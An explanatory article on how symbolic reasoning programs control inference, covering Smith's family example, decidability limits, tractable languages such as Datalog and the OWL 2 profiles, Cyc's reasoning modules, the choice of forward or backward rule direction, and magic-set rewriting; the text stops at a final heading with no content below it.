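# Inference control in symbolic AI: how a reasoning program decides which inferences to make

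## What inference control is and why a reasoning program needs it

Inference control determines which inference a reasoning program makes next, which inferences it never makes, and when it stops. Such programs belong to symbolic AI, the branch of artificial intelligence that stores knowledge as explicit statements and derives further statements from them by logical rules. Theorem provers, expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's rules, for instance in medicine), and the programming language Prolog all work this way. Reasoning programs need inference control because even a dozen stored statements can permit far more inferences than a question needs, most of them irrelevant to it.

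### The parts of a reasoning program

A program's knowledge base is the set of facts and rules it has stored. *Controlling Inference* (Smith, 1986), a Stanford doctoral thesis, uses a very small one about a family. This knowledge base holds five facts: Larry is Rob's brother, Bill is Rob's father, Terry is Rob's mother, Bill is Pat's father, and Bill is Larry's father. It also holds rules, including one that defines a father as a male parent.

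The inference engine is the part of the program that derives new conclusions by applying rules to facts. Each application is one inference step, such as deriving "Bill is Rob's parent" from "Bill is Rob's father" and the definition of a father.

That step is an example of forward reasoning, which derives consequences from known facts. Backward reasoning starts from a question and works back to the facts that would answer it. If the question is who Rob's parents are, the engine can use the definition of a father in reverse and look for an answer to the smaller question of who Rob's father is. This smaller question is a subgoal, and its answer is in the knowledge base.

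An engine is sound if it derives only what follows from its knowledge base. Terry is Rob's mother and Larry is Rob's brother, but a sound engine does not conclude that Terry is Larry's mother, because the five facts allow the two brothers to be half-brothers. An engine is complete if, given enough time, it derives every answer that follows. An engine that returns only Larry when asked for Rob's siblings is incomplete, because Pat has the same father as Rob and is therefore also a sibling.

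Smith defines control as a limit on which inference steps an inference engine may take at each stage. With no control, any step whose premises are available is as likely as any other. With total control, the engine may take only one step at each stage. A control policy is a way of deciding which steps to allow. A builder can fix the policy in the program's code, write it as rules, or let the program learn it.

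### One question, more than forty steps

Smith's example has hardly more family rules than facts. The rules are eight definitions and a statement that siblinghood is mutual. Brothers are male siblings and sisters are female siblings. Siblings are two different people with a parent in common. Fathers are male parents and mothers are female parents, "child" is the reverse of "parent", and sons and daughters are male and female children.

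Now somebody asks who Rob's siblings are, and the engine reasons backward. Four rules can each turn this question into a subgoal: find Rob's brothers, find his sisters, find people who have Rob as a sibling, or find people who share a parent with him.

Suppose it takes the last of these. The subgoal has three parts: find a parent of Rob, find somebody with that same parent, and check that this somebody is not Rob. For each of the first two parts, four rules apply again, since the engine may look for a parent by way of fathers, mothers, children and so on. Each of those choices opens others. Smith counts more than forty possible backward steps for this one question, and he reaches that figure only by leaving out repeated use of the same definition. (Most of the definitions work in both directions, so an engine can turn "sibling" into "brother", "brother" back into "sibling", and carry on like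 that.)

The number of possible forward steps is even larger, because it includes conclusions that don't lead to Rob and steps that combine two rules into a new rule. The example doesn't even include cousins, aunts, in-laws or ancestors. Smith concedes that it looks like a toy, but calls it "a difficult and all too common toy".

A person who glances at the five facts finds both answers almost at once. Larry is recorded as a brother, and Pat takes a little longer to find, through Bill. The engine can't take in all the facts at a glance. If it tries brothers first and stops when it finds Larry, it does very little work but misses Pat.

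The count of steps also understates the problem, because the engine must choose what order to take them in. In Smith's example, the knowledge base says that A has property P, that B has property P, and that whatever has P also has Q. The question is whether A has Q. Only five inference steps are possible, forward and backward together, and some of them must wait for others. Even so, there are 90 legal sequences, counting those that stop early. Two steps are enough to answer the question. The engine can either derive forward that A has Q and match this against the question, or reduce the question to whether A has P and look that up. One of the five steps, deriving that B has Q, doesn't help answer the question.

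Reducing the number of choices at each step can help a reasoning program much more than a faster computer does. If every subgoal offers four ways to continue, there are about a million paths ten levels down and about a trillion twenty levels down. A computer a thousand times faster reaches only five levels deeper in the same time. A policy that cuts the choices at each level from four to two reduces the number of paths at twenty levels to about a million.

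### Why some runs have to be cut off

Besides size, a reasoning program faces a second difficulty with questions whose answer is "this does not follow", and no amount of speed removes it.

It arises in first-order logic, the standard language for stating facts and rules about objects. First-order logic has names for things and for relations between them, the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if", and the phrases "for every" and "there is". According to *Logic and Logic Programming* (1992), Kurt Gödel and Jacques Herbrand both showed in 1930 that every logically true statement has a formal proof, and that a procedure exists for finding it. So a builder can write a complete engine for the whole language. By trying possible proofs in a systematic order, the engine will eventually prove any statement that follows from the knowledge base.

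If the statement does not follow, the engine may search forever. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that, for first-order logic as a whole, there is no second procedure that could run alongside the first and recognise the statements that do not follow. Turing's argument relies on the fact that, for any computer program, we can write axioms describing its steps so that "this program halts" follows from the axioms exactly when the program halts. An engine that could always determine whether a statement follows could therefore determine whether any program halts, which Turing had already shown to be impossible.

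The theorem rules out a general method, but engines often do establish that a particular statement does not follow, for instance by running out of possible steps. The builder cannot guarantee that they will. An engine that has searched for an hour without finding a proof may be a minute away from one, or there may be none to find, and no test can always tell which. Similarly, Smith notes that no test can always determine in advance whether a given collection of facts can send an engine into an infinite loop.

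Someone therefore has to decide when the program should give up, unless its builder accepts a restricted language in which reasoning is sure to end. If the program runs out of time, it should report "no proof found". Treating that result as "false" adds an assumption that the search did not establish.

### Three criteria, and three absurd designs

Smith judges a control policy by three criteria: it should keep the inferences that the task needs, require little work to make inferences, and require little work to decide which inferences to make.

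Smith calls the first criterion "completeness", but he means something weaker than logical completeness. A logically complete engine can reach every answer to every question that its language can express. Smith asks only that the policy permit the steps needed for the problems the system will face. The two requirements are equivalent for some systems but differ for many specialised ones, such as a program that diagnoses blood infections and does not need to prove theorems about geometry.

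It is easy to satisfy any two of the criteria if one ignores the third, and Smith describes three designs that do so.

- One policy throws out every inference step. The program answers "I don't know" to every question, and it does so very fast. Both costs are close to zero, and the program is useless.
- Another policy makes every inference that is one step away, then every inference that is two steps away, and so on. It loses nothing and spends almost no effort on decisions. Its inference cost is enormous.
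- The last policy first solves the problem by every possible approach, compares the results, and then directs the engine along the ideal sequence of steps. The engine wastes no inference and misses nothing, but the deciding has cost more than solving the problem would have.

Smith's own description of these examples is "a bit silly." They show that meeting two of the criteria is easy, so a claim about a control method means little unless we know how the method does on the third. They don't show that a good compromise is out of reach. A check that takes one second and saves ten seconds of inference on a hard question is worth running. But on a question the engine would have answered in a tenth of a second, the same check makes the program about ten times slower. A builder therefore has to consider the total time spent on control and inference, over the questions the program actually receives.

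That sum also depends on when the program makes its control decisions. If it orders its rules once, when somebody enters them, it spreads the work of deciding over every later question. If it picks the best rule afresh before each use, it has to do this work at every inference step, but it can take the current question into account. Smith calls these two extremes compile-time and run-time control, and many intermediate approaches are possible.

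The problem of making too many inferences or too few also arises outside logic. In *The control of reasoning under uncertainty*, Cohen describes a patient with a high temperature, a symptom that fits dozens of diseases, perhaps hundreds. A doctor who pursues all of them gets lost, and one who restricts the inferences too tightly misses the right diagnosis. Cohen adds a concern that theorem provers don't have. A doctor, or a program that advises one, can also order tests, and unnecessary tests cause the patient discomfort and sometimes harm, while unnecessary inferences only waste machine time.

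### How control became a subject of its own

The builders of the earliest reasoning programs faced this problem. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist in the 1950s to prove theorems from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. The program worked backward from the theorem and used a few simple tests to choose among subgoals. Smith recounts that its designers spent pages on the evidence that unguided search would never find the proofs.

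In the 1960s many researchers turned to resolution, a single inference rule that suffices for all of first-order logic. In 1969 Cordell Green showed how one could use it to answer questions, make plans and even write programs. The results disappointed people. In his memoir *The Early Years of Logic Programming* (1988), Kowalski, one of the field's founders, calls the resolution systems of the time "intolerably redundant". One widely used form tried to solve a rule's conditions in every possible order. A rule with ten conditions has 3,628,800 orders, which all lead to the same answers. Later versions removed this redundancy, but by then, Kowalski writes, most North American researchers had given up on general theorem provers. They preferred to write knowledge as procedures, which specify what to do as well as what is true.

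Carl Hewitt's language Planner reflected that preference, and it shows what a procedure adds to a logical statement. In Planner, the single statement "A if B" could become any of four procedures: to show A, show B; to show that B is false, show that A is false; when B is asserted, assert A; when A is asserted to be false, assert that B is false. All four have the same logical content, but they differ in when the program uses it and for what purpose.

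Before Kowalski arrived at similar ideas in 1972, Pat Hayes had argued at Edinburgh that computation is controlled deduction. Kowalski reports that Hayes objected when Kowalski seemed to be claiming the credit. Hayes set out his view in the 1973 paper "Computation and Deduction", and Kowalski summarized his own in the title of a 1979 article, "Algorithm = Logic + Control". The logic states what is true about the problem, the control determines how the engine uses those truths, and together they determine what the program does.

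They disagreed about which part a programmer should change. Hayes, in a design called Golux, wanted to vary only the control and leave the logic alone. Prolog does roughly the opposite. Its control is fixed, so a programmer who wants different behaviour rewrites the logic. For example, the family rule that siblinghood runs both ways can make a Prolog program swap Rob and Larry back and forth without end. The Prolog programmer rewrites the rule so that the swap happens only once. A programmer following Golux's approach would keep the rule, since it is true, and instruct the engine not to take up a subgoal that it is already working on. Kowalski regards both kinds of change as legitimate.

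The separation is useful to anyone who has to vouch for a program. If the engine is sound, a change of control cannot make it derive something that does not follow. It can only make answers come sooner, come later or fail to come. (This holds as long as the program never treats a failure to prove something as evidence that it is false. Many programs do exactly that, and for them control can change the answers.)

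In the note *How to control reasoning* (1985), John McCarthy, who had worked on logical AI since the 1950s, complained that people had been proposing since at least the early 1970s to give a theorem prover sentences about what it ought to do, but that no one had worked out what form those sentences should take or how a prover should use them. Builders of expert systems tended to neglect control. Cohen reports a strong belief among them that a system's power lay in its subject knowledge, and that plain forward or backward reasoning would do for the rest. Smith finds that MYCIN, a well-known program for diagnosing infections, did contain control, but much of it was hidden in the order in which its builders had listed the rules and the conditions inside each rule.

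### The choices a builder faces

The builder first chooses a language, because the language determines whether reasoning is guaranteed to end. The builder then chooses whether the engine reasons from the facts, from the question, or from both. In each case, the engine will often have several subgoals and rules to choose from, so it needs an order for trying them. It also needs a way to detect when it is repeating itself or following an endless path.

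If a fixed order for trying rules isn't good enough, the builder can write meta-rules, which are rules about when to use other rules. A theorem prover must instead keep choosing which derived statement to work on next, often from a huge number. No single policy does best on every problem, so a program may try several and must then divide its limited time and memory among them. It can also learn from records of earlier proofs which choices tended to help.

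Any of these decisions can make the program miss answers without any sign that it has done so. The builder therefore still has to test whether inference control has changed what the program concludes, and keep a record of the reasoning that someone else can check.

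## Choosing a language in which reasoning is sure to end

A builder settles part of the control problem before writing any control policy by deciding what kinds of statement the knowledge base may contain. Full first-order logic can express a wide range of facts, but no engine for it is guaranteed to finish reasoning about every question. Restricting the language can guarantee that reasoning ends, but it also prevents the program from storing some facts.

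### Why a richer language makes reasoning harder

Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, start from the requirement that the rest of a program be able to find out whether a statement is true, given everything in the knowledge base. Looking up stored sentences isn't enough, because a search for "p or q" would fail if somebody had entered "q or p". Other parts of the program will call the inference engine constantly, so both its answers and its running time must be dependable.

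With first-order logic, answering such questions amounts to proving theorems, so Church and Turing's limit applies. Removing "for every" and "there is" from the language makes every question answerable in finite time. But the problem is then co-NP-complete, so computer scientists strongly doubt that any method can solve every case in a reasonable time.

These are worst-case results, and Levesque and Brachman grant that a theorem prover may do well on most questions. How much the exceptions matter depends on the use. A mathematician with an open problem may be willing to let a prover run for months, but a robot that needs to know where its umbrella is can't get stuck on a hard subgoal. The robot might do all right on average, but Levesque and Brachman point out that nobody seems able to characterise an average case.

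Levesque and Brachman are not satisfied with stopping the engine after a fixed time. The program's conclusions then depend on how the particular prover works as well as on the knowledge base, so the builder can no longer specify what they will be. In their words, "we can guarantee getting an answer, but not the one we wanted". They prefer to restrict what goes into the knowledge base so that the engine can work out exactly what follows from it.

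### What the restricted languages leave out

Mathematicians use first-order logic to describe infinite collections. Knowledge bases mostly describe finite ones, such as a family or a university, and use the logic's expressive power to record partial knowledge. For example, a user can record that either Bill or George is Sue's parent without saying which, or that Bill has a male cousin without naming him. An engine that reasons from such statements may have to work through all the possibilities they leave open. Levesque and Brachman compare languages by how much partial knowledge each can express.

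A database allows almost none. Their example is a table of university courses, two of them in computer science. Database users assume that different names stand for different things and that the list is complete, so the engine can find the number of courses by counting rows. Without these assumptions, the listed facts don't imply that the department offers two courses, because two course codes might name the same course and other courses might be missing. Suppose somebody then learns that csc148 or csc149 (or both) is also a computer science course, and that csc373 is the only such course with an odd number. This rules out csc149, so csc148 must be the third course, but the database can't store either piece of information needed to reach that conclusion.

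Logic programs, such as those in Prolog, add rules of the form "if all of these hold, then this holds". They still can't record that one of two things is true without recording which. But they allow function symbols, which build new names out of old ones ("the father of Rob"), and this alone removes the guarantee that reasoning ends.

Semantic networks store types and two-place relations as a graph. A fact with three parts, such as John's mark of 85 in a particular course, needs an extra object for the grade, with links to John, the course and the mark. This restriction lets the engine answer many questions by following links. To find an attribute of Clyde the elephant, it starts at Clyde and follows links up through the types he belongs to.

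Frame languages give types more structure, as in "a computer science student who takes at least three graduate courses". An engine can work out from the descriptions alone that people with at least three male children are among the people with at least two children. Inferring that one type includes another is called subsumption.

### How one addition can make a language intractable

Two frame languages in the same paper, FL⁻ and FL, differ by a single construct. FL⁻ can describe "a person whose every friend is a doctor" and "a person who has a friend", and can join descriptions with "and". FL can also narrow a relation, as in "a person whose every *male* friend is a doctor". Neither language has "or" or "not".

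Levesque and Brachman give a fast subsumption test for FL⁻. The engine first removes nested "and"s from both descriptions and merges separate conditions on the same relation, so that, for example, each description has one list of requirements that every friend must meet. Then, for each part of the more general description, it looks for something in the other description that guarantees it. The work grows with the square of the descriptions' length.

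FL almost certainly has no fast subsumption test. Levesque and Brachman show how to translate sentences built from "and", "or" and "not" into FL descriptions, so that one sentence implies another exactly when one description falls under the other. A fast subsumption test for FL would therefore also be a fast test for implication between such sentences, and hardly anyone believes one exists.

The difficulty comes from having to reason by cases, even though FL has no "or". Suppose that all of Ann's friends who have a child are doctors, and that all of her friends whose every child is a doctor are doctors themselves. Then all her friends are doctors. Those with children are doctors by the first assumption. A childless friend has no child who isn't a doctor, so the second assumption makes him a doctor too. FL can express both assumptions, but neither is enough by itself, so the engine has to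 consider both cases.

Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, call the computational difficulty of inference "perilously sensitive" to small changes in the language. Adding one harmless-looking construct can remove a language's guarantee, so every extension needs its own analysis.

### Datalog, and a count that forces reasoning to stop

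Datalog, a rule language from database research, keeps Prolog's if-then rules but has no function symbols. It also requires every variable in a rule's conclusion to appear in the rule's conditions. The rules can therefore recombine names already in the knowledge base but can't create new ones.

A knowledge base might name 100 people and record who is whose parent. Under its two rules, a parent is an ancestor, and so is a parent of an ancestor. An ancestor fact has two places, each filled by one of the 100 names, so there can be at most 100 × 100 = 10,000 such facts. Forward reasoning applies the rules in rounds and stops when a round adds no new facts. Every earlier round adds at least one of the 10,000 possible facts, so the reasoning must eventually stop.

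The argument holds even when the data are wrong. In a real family nobody is their own ancestor, so the true limit is 4,950. But the engine still stops if somebody mistakenly enters that Bill is his own grandfather.

The argument fails if the language has even one function symbol, such as "father of". Given the rule that the father of a person is a person, and the fact "Rob is a person", the engine derives that the father of Rob is a person, then that the father of the father of Rob is a person, and so on. Every step produces a new name, so the number of possible facts has no limit.

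The guarantee also requires a suitable engine. Prolog's backward reasoning can loop even on Datalog rules, as it did with Rob and Larry, unless the engine keeps a table of the subgoals it has already met (tabling). Plain Datalog also can't express that everybody has a father without naming each father.

### Description logics and the OWL 2 profiles

Description logics are a family of languages descended from frame languages like FL⁻. Each uses a fixed set of constructs to describe classes of things and two-place relations between them. Many can express "every person has a father" without naming anyone. The counting argument for Datalog then no longer works, because the engine may have to introduce an unnamed father, then that father's father, and so on. To stop this, engines commonly compare each new individual with the earlier ones. The knowledge base contains only finitely many descriptions,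 so a new individual eventually repeats an earlier pattern, and the engine can stop extending the chain.

The best-known language of this kind is OWL 2, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for ontologies (shared vocabularies with formal definitions). Its full decidable version is OWL 2 DL. The standard also defines three smaller versions, called profiles, each with a stronger guarantee. In the table, "polynomial" means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the knowledge base's size, such as its square or cube.

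| Language | Intended use | Worst-case work | Example of what it can't express |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWL 2 DL | Detailed definitions | Always ends, but can grow doubly exponentially | A three-place relation, except through an extra object |
| OWL 2 EL | Very large vocabularies, such as medical terms | Polynomial | That "child of" is the reverse of "parent of" |
| OWL 2 QL | Questions over large databases | As the data grows, no worse than an ordinary database query | That an ancestor's ancestor is an ancestor |
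| OWL 2 RL | Rule engines | Polynomial | That every person has a parent, who may be unnamed |

The polynomial guarantees cover basic tasks, such as testing whether one class includes another or whether a named individual belongs to a class. More complicated queries can take more computation. The profiles exclude different features, so a builder can't just pick the smallest one. A family knowledge base that needs both reversed relations and unnamed parents fits neither EL nor RL. QL can handle both, as long as the knowledge base doesn't also need to find ancestors.

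### Why reasoning that ends can still take too long

Reasoning that is proven to end may still take far too long. The same 100 names that allow 10,000 two-place facts allow a million three-place facts and 10²⁰ ten-place facts. A Datalog rule with ten variables can be filled in 10²⁰ ways, and an engine that tried a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all. Good engines avoid most of this work by letting one condition narrow the choices for the next, but the termination proof doesn't guarantee that they will succeed.

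Either-or statements have the same effect. In lecture slides on the trade-off, Brachman and Levesque (2005) consider a list of statements, each giving two equations of which at least one holds. Thirty such statements produce 2³⁰ combinations, so a method that goes through every case must solve about a billion systems of equations, even if it solves each one quickly. Doubly exponential growth is far worse, since 2 raised to the power 2⁵ is about four billion and 2 raised to the power 2⁶ is about 18 billion billion.

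Even a polynomial-time guarantee can be useless when there are many statements. If the work grows with the cube of the number of statements, a million statements may require 10¹⁸ steps, which would take about 32 years at a billion steps per second. A first-order prover with no guarantee may still answer a particular question instantly. A builder therefore needs timings on realistic questions as well as a theorem about the language.

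### Cyc's case for an expressive language

Restricted languages also exclude facts that some programs need. According to *Applying the Closed World Assumption to SUMO-based FOL Ontologies* (2018), OWL 2 can't fully handle general ontologies such as Cyc, DOLCE and SUMO, which require at least full first-order logic. In a 1991 reply to Levesque and Brachman, Doyle and Patil argued against restricting the language. One reason to share their doubts is that a builder who can't express a fact in the language may put it in ordinary program code, where the engine can't reason with it and the language's guarantee doesn't apply.

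Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give a machine common sense through hand-written statements, is an ambitious attempt to avoid such restrictions. Lenat and Marcus (2023) recount in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that Cyc began with frames and simple if-then rules, but its builders came to think they needed a language as expressive as English. People routinely talk about what one government wants another to fear a third will do. Ordinary first-order logic has no direct way to put one statement inside another like this, but Cyc's language, CycL, does.

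Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), a brochure from the company that develops Cyc, gives a more everyday example, the rule that narrowing a pipe raises the pressure upstream. CycL expresses this as one relation with seven arguments, whereas a language with only two-place relations would need several of them. Cycorp reports using the rule for oil pipelines, blood vessels, traffic and drinking straws.

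To get answers in reasonable time, Cyc separates what it stores from how it reasons. Every statement has a version in CycL, and Cyc may also store it in other forms, each suited to a special-purpose reasoning module. For example, to determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover might have to chain together dozens of facts about what lies inside what. Cyc's module for such relations works out all the indirect links in advance and stores them, so it needs only a single lookup. Other modules solve systems of linear equations, apply the quadratic formula or balance chemical equations. Cyc had 20 such modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

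Given a question, Cyc runs the most efficient module that can make progress, then does the same with what remains, until it has an answer or reaches its resource limit. When a new application runs too slowly, Cycorp's staff show Cyc's chain of reasoning to human experts and ask how they avoid such laborious steps. The answer often becomes a new module. Even with these modules, Cyc still has to choose where to search. Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey (2016), in *Controlling Search in Very Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases*, improved Cyc's search by ordering subgoals according to a statistical prediction of which ones Cyc could answer.

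Cyc once also had a general theorem prover, which it used as a last resort. Lenat writes that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out, so Cycorp "quietly turned the general theorem prover off" about ten years before the 2023 paper. The only effect he reports is that Cyc sometimes runs a bit faster.

That is good evidence that this prover was useless within the time Cyc could give it, but not that the million queries had no answers. Without the prover, Cyc can answer only the queries its modules can handle, and nobody has a simple description of which true conclusions they miss. Levesque and Brachman disliked time limits because they create the same uncertainty. Lenat and Marcus also concede that, even with this design, Cyc is often not fast enough.

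Still, Cyc's approach has much in common with restricted languages. The module that locates Austin, like a Datalog engine finding ancestors, derives every indirect link among a finite set of names, so it must stop. Someone building an OWL knowledge base picks one restricted language for all of it, while Cyc can use a different restricted form for each subgoal. Levesque and Brachman describe a small forerunner, KRYPTON, which paired a first-order theorem prover with a fast subsumption test for frames. They note that the hard part is dividing the work so that the specialised reasoners cooperate without interfering with each other.

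Outsiders have had little chance to judge how well Cyc does this. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes its reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed. In *Cyc*, an essay that circulated in 2025, Liu calls the project a failure after 40 years and 200 million dollars. Liu mainly objects that Cyc shows no sign of general intelligence, a separate question from whether its modules make an expressive language usable. In 1995 Lenat himself asked how far a user would get with something simpler that lacked everyday common sense. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) reports that researchers still haven't settled the question.

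Most builders work on a subject narrower than common sense and can investigate this question for their own case. Levesque and Brachman think it naive to write down first-order sentences and expect a theorem prover with a few heuristics to make them usable later. They recommend first working out which forms of statement the subject needs. They cite James Allen's representation of time as a good example because Allen states which facts about time his system can't represent and what computational advantage he gets in return.

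## Choosing between reasoning from facts and reasoning from questions

An engine can apply the same rules forward or backward, even in a language as restricted as Datalog. A sound and complete engine reaches the same answers either way, but one direction can take thousands of times more work than the other.

### What speaks for each direction

A question usually names a person or thing, which narrows a backward search. *Magic Sets*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of finding Julia's grandparents. A backward engine looks up Julia's parents and then their parents, at most six people. A forward engine derives every parent and grandparent relationship in the database and uses the question only at the end.

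Backward reasoning also wastes work in other ways. Treitel and Genesereth (1986), in *Choosing Directions for Rules*, point out that the engine may try several rules on a subgoal when the facts support only one of them. An engine that discards its results also has to repeat the work when the same subgoal recurs. Forward reasoning does the work once and stores the conclusion, which the engine may use to answer many later questions or none.

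Which method takes less time therefore depends on how many questions arrive before the data change. Suppose deriving everything forward takes an hour, answering one question backward takes two seconds, and looking up a stored answer takes almost no time. Forward reasoning then takes less time overall only if users ask more than about 1,800 questions. If the data change every night and users ask only 500 questions a day, backward reasoning needs about 17 minutes a day instead of an hour.

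*Goal-Driven Query Answering over First- and Second-Order Dependencies with Equality* (Tsamoura and Motik, 2024) gives much the same criteria for choosing. Deriving everything tends to be worthwhile if the data rarely change or if nobody knows the questions in advance. For plain Datalog, an engine can also update its stored conclusions after a change instead of deriving them all again, which makes forward reasoning more attractive.

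### Choosing a direction for every rule at once

A builder can choose a direction separately for each rule in the knowledge base. Treitel and Genesereth give a method for making these choices that keeps total computation as low as possible.

The method starts with a graph in which each rule is a point. If the conclusion of one rule can match a condition of another, an arrow runs from the first rule to the second, and the first is called a predecessor of the second. The method assumes that this rule graph has no cycles.

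Each rule x has two estimated costs: f(x) for using it forward and b(x) for using it backward. The variable v(x) is 1 if the rule runs forward and 0 if it runs backward. The builder wants to minimise the sum, over all rules, of

v(x)f(x) + (1 − v(x))b(x).

The one constraint, which Treitel and Genesereth call coherence, is that a rule can run forward only if all its predecessors do. In symbols, v(y) ≥ v(x) whenever y is a predecessor of x. The constraint is needed because a forward rule works from stored facts, and a backward predecessor doesn't store its conclusions in advance. Coherence also means that the work a rule requires doesn't depend on the directions of the rules after it, so the builder can find the total by adding up the work for each rule.

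Suppose three rules form a chain, so that rule 1 supplies facts to rule 2, and rule 2 supplies facts to rule 3. Their forward costs are 10, 40 and 5, and their backward costs are 30, 20 and 50. Coherence leaves four choices:

| Rules that run forward | Cost of rule 1 | Cost of rule 2 | Cost of rule 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Rule 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Rules 1 and 2 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
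| All three | 10 | 40 | 5 | 55 |

Picking the direction with the lower number for each rule separately would give 10 + 20 + 5 = 35, but rule 3 would then run forward while rule 2 ran backward, which breaks the constraint. A builder who switched one rule at a time and stopped when the total rose would also go wrong, because switching rule 2 raises the total from 80 to 100 and only the next switch lowers it to 55.

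With 50 rules there can be up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion, but the builder doesn't have to go through them all. If v(x) can take any value between 0 and 1, the task becomes a linear program (minimising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities), which known methods can solve in polynomial time.

The solution to a linear program could in principle be to run a rule 0.4 forward, which is meaningless. Treitel and Genesereth prove that this problem always has a best solution in whole numbers. The builder can raise or lower the value of all the rules that share a fraction by the same small amount without breaking any inequality, because those rules stay equal to each other and the remaining rules have different values. The cost changes at a constant rate, so at least one of the two directions doesn't increase it. The builder can keep moving the shared value in that direction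 until it reaches 0, 1 or the value of another group, and repeat this until no fractions remain. In the chain, setting v to 1, 0.4 and 0.4 gives a cost of 70, and raising the last two values to 1 reduces it to 55.

Treitel and Genesereth suggest that a builder with limited storage add the limit as another inequality, but then the argument about whole numbers fails. Suppose each forward rule in the chain fills one gigabyte and only two are available. The linear program reaches its minimum of 67.5 at 1, ½ and ½. The best choice a builder can actually make is to run only rule 1 forward, which gives an objective value of 80. Finding such choices in a large knowledge base calls for integer programming, which has no known polynomial-time method.

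### Why duplicate answers make the choice hard

The method also assumes that no rule produces the same answer twice, but many ordinary rules do. If a rule defines siblings as people who share a parent, a backward engine finds a full sibling twice, once through the mother and once through the father. A forward engine drops the second conclusion because it is already stored.

Suppose a rule for cousins finds a parent's sibling, then that sibling's children. If the sibling rule runs backward and returns Aunt Mary twice, the engine looks for Mary's children twice. This adds work if the rule for finding children also runs backward. If that rule runs forward, the children are already stored, and the duplicate doesn't increase the work of deriving them. The extra work therefore depends on the directions of both rules, so the formula would need to multiply their two variables, which a linear program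 can't do.

Treitel and Genesereth report that the problem is then NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for many other problems for which none has been found. They are not very discouraged, because the difficulty grows exponentially only with the number of rules that produce duplicates. With five such rules, the builder can try all 32 combinations of directions and solve a linear program for each. They also had to construct a contrived set of rules for the proof, and they expect a guided search to handle most real programs quickly.

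Recursive rules, such as the one for ancestors, create cycles in the rule graph. Coherence requires all the rules in a cycle to run in the same direction, so the method could treat them as a single rule. But Treitel and Genesereth had no way to estimate how much computation that rule would take.

### Where the cost estimates fail

The linear program finds the best choice according to estimates of the computation required. Treitel and Genesereth calculate these estimates by simulating the reasoning with expected numbers of facts. To predict how often two values will match, they assume that every possible value is equally common. If students' ages run from 12 to 50, two random students would then have about a 1 in 38 chance of being the same age. Treitel and Genesereth say the true figure in a computer science department may be about 1 in 5, because most students are close in age. In that case,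 the simulation would predict less than a seventh of the real number of matches.

A few very common values can make a rule produce far more combinations than it would if all values were equally common. Suppose a network has 1,000 accounts and 10,000 facts about who follows whom, and a rule combines "x follows y" with "y follows z". If all accounts appeared equally often, the rule would produce 10,000 × 10,000 / 1,000 = 100,000 combinations. But if one popular account has 900 followers and follows 900 accounts, the rule produces 900 × 900 = 810,000 combinations through that account alone.

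An error of this size can easily reverse the choice of direction. In the chain of three rules, running every rule forward is best only if rule 2's forward cost is below 65. If the estimate of 40 is too low by a factor of eight, the true cost is 320, and running every rule forward has a total cost of 335, compared with 80 for the best alternative.

Treitel and Genesereth admit that uneven data can make the estimates "arbitrarily badly wrong". They let the user enter the true probability of a match, or mark particular values as common or rare, but this helps only if the user knows the data is uneven. The simulation also multiplies the probabilities of separate matches as if they were independent. Two people with the same address are much more likely than average to share a surname, so a rule that requires both will match more often than the simulation predicts.

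### Magic sets

Another approach keeps the forward-reasoning engine but changes the rules. *Magic Sets and Other Strange Ways to Implement Logic Programs* (Bancilhon, Maier and colleagues, 1986) showed how to rewrite rules so that forward reasoning derives fewer facts irrelevant to the question. The engine can still use efficient database methods to combine whole tables at once.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Driven Reasoning in DatalogMTL with Magic Sets*, give a small example about a viral post. A user took part in spreading the post if he or she interacted with somebody who took part:

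```
took_part(x) ← interacted(x, y), took_part(y)
```

The question is whether Arthur took part. The rewriting adds a new relation, here called "relevant", which holds the people whose participation could matter to the answer:

```
relevant(Arthur)
relevant(y) ← relevant(x), interacted(x, y)
took_part(x) ← relevant(x), interacted(x, y), took_part(y)
```

Suppose Arthur interacted with Clara, Clara interacted with Dev, and the data include the fact that Dev took part. Beatrice also interacted with Dev, but no chain of interactions leads from Arthur to her. With the original rule, the engine derives that Clara, Beatrice and Arthur took part. With the new rules, it first derives that Clara and Dev are relevant, then that Clara and Arthur took part, and it derives nothing about Beatrice.

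The new rules derive four facts and the original rule derives three, so the rewriting is slightly worse on this tiny example. But if a million people were in Beatrice's position, the original rule would derive 1,000,002 facts and the new rules would still derive four.

For larger sets of rules, the rewriting program first marks which places in the question hold a known value and which are open. For each rule that could answer the question, it works out which values will be known when the engine reaches each condition, and it adds a "relevant" test to the rule. For each condition that other rules define, it also adds a rule that collects the values worth asking about.

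According to the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Datalog*, the rewritten rules give the same answers as the originals on any data. The chapter also shows that a forward engine running the rewritten rules derives the same facts as a backward procedure that keeps a table of its subgoals. A builder can therefore use a forward engine and still start the search from the question.

The basic version of the rewriting does not keep track of when two unknown values in a subgoal must be equal. In the chapter's example of such a subgoal, an ordinary backward search visits nine subgoals regardless of the size of the data, but the rewritten rules produce more facts as the data grow because they record only which values are known. A further rewriting step fixes this by creating a separate relation for the case where the two values are equal.

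Wang and colleagues extended magic sets to rules about time and compared the rewritten rules with full forward reasoning in the same engine. On a university benchmark with a million facts, all 119 questions ran at least 1.95 times faster. The gains were largest when the fact in question did not follow, because the engine then had to derive everything under the original rules, which took more than 100,000 seconds. All of those questions ran at least 12 times faster, and three quarters of them ran more than 128 times faster. On another benchmark, where very few facts were relevant to each question, every question ran more than 69,000 times faster. Rewriting the rules took less than a hundredth of a second. However, all the questions were yes-or-no questions about a particular fact, which are the kind magic sets can help most with.

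### What current Datalog engines do

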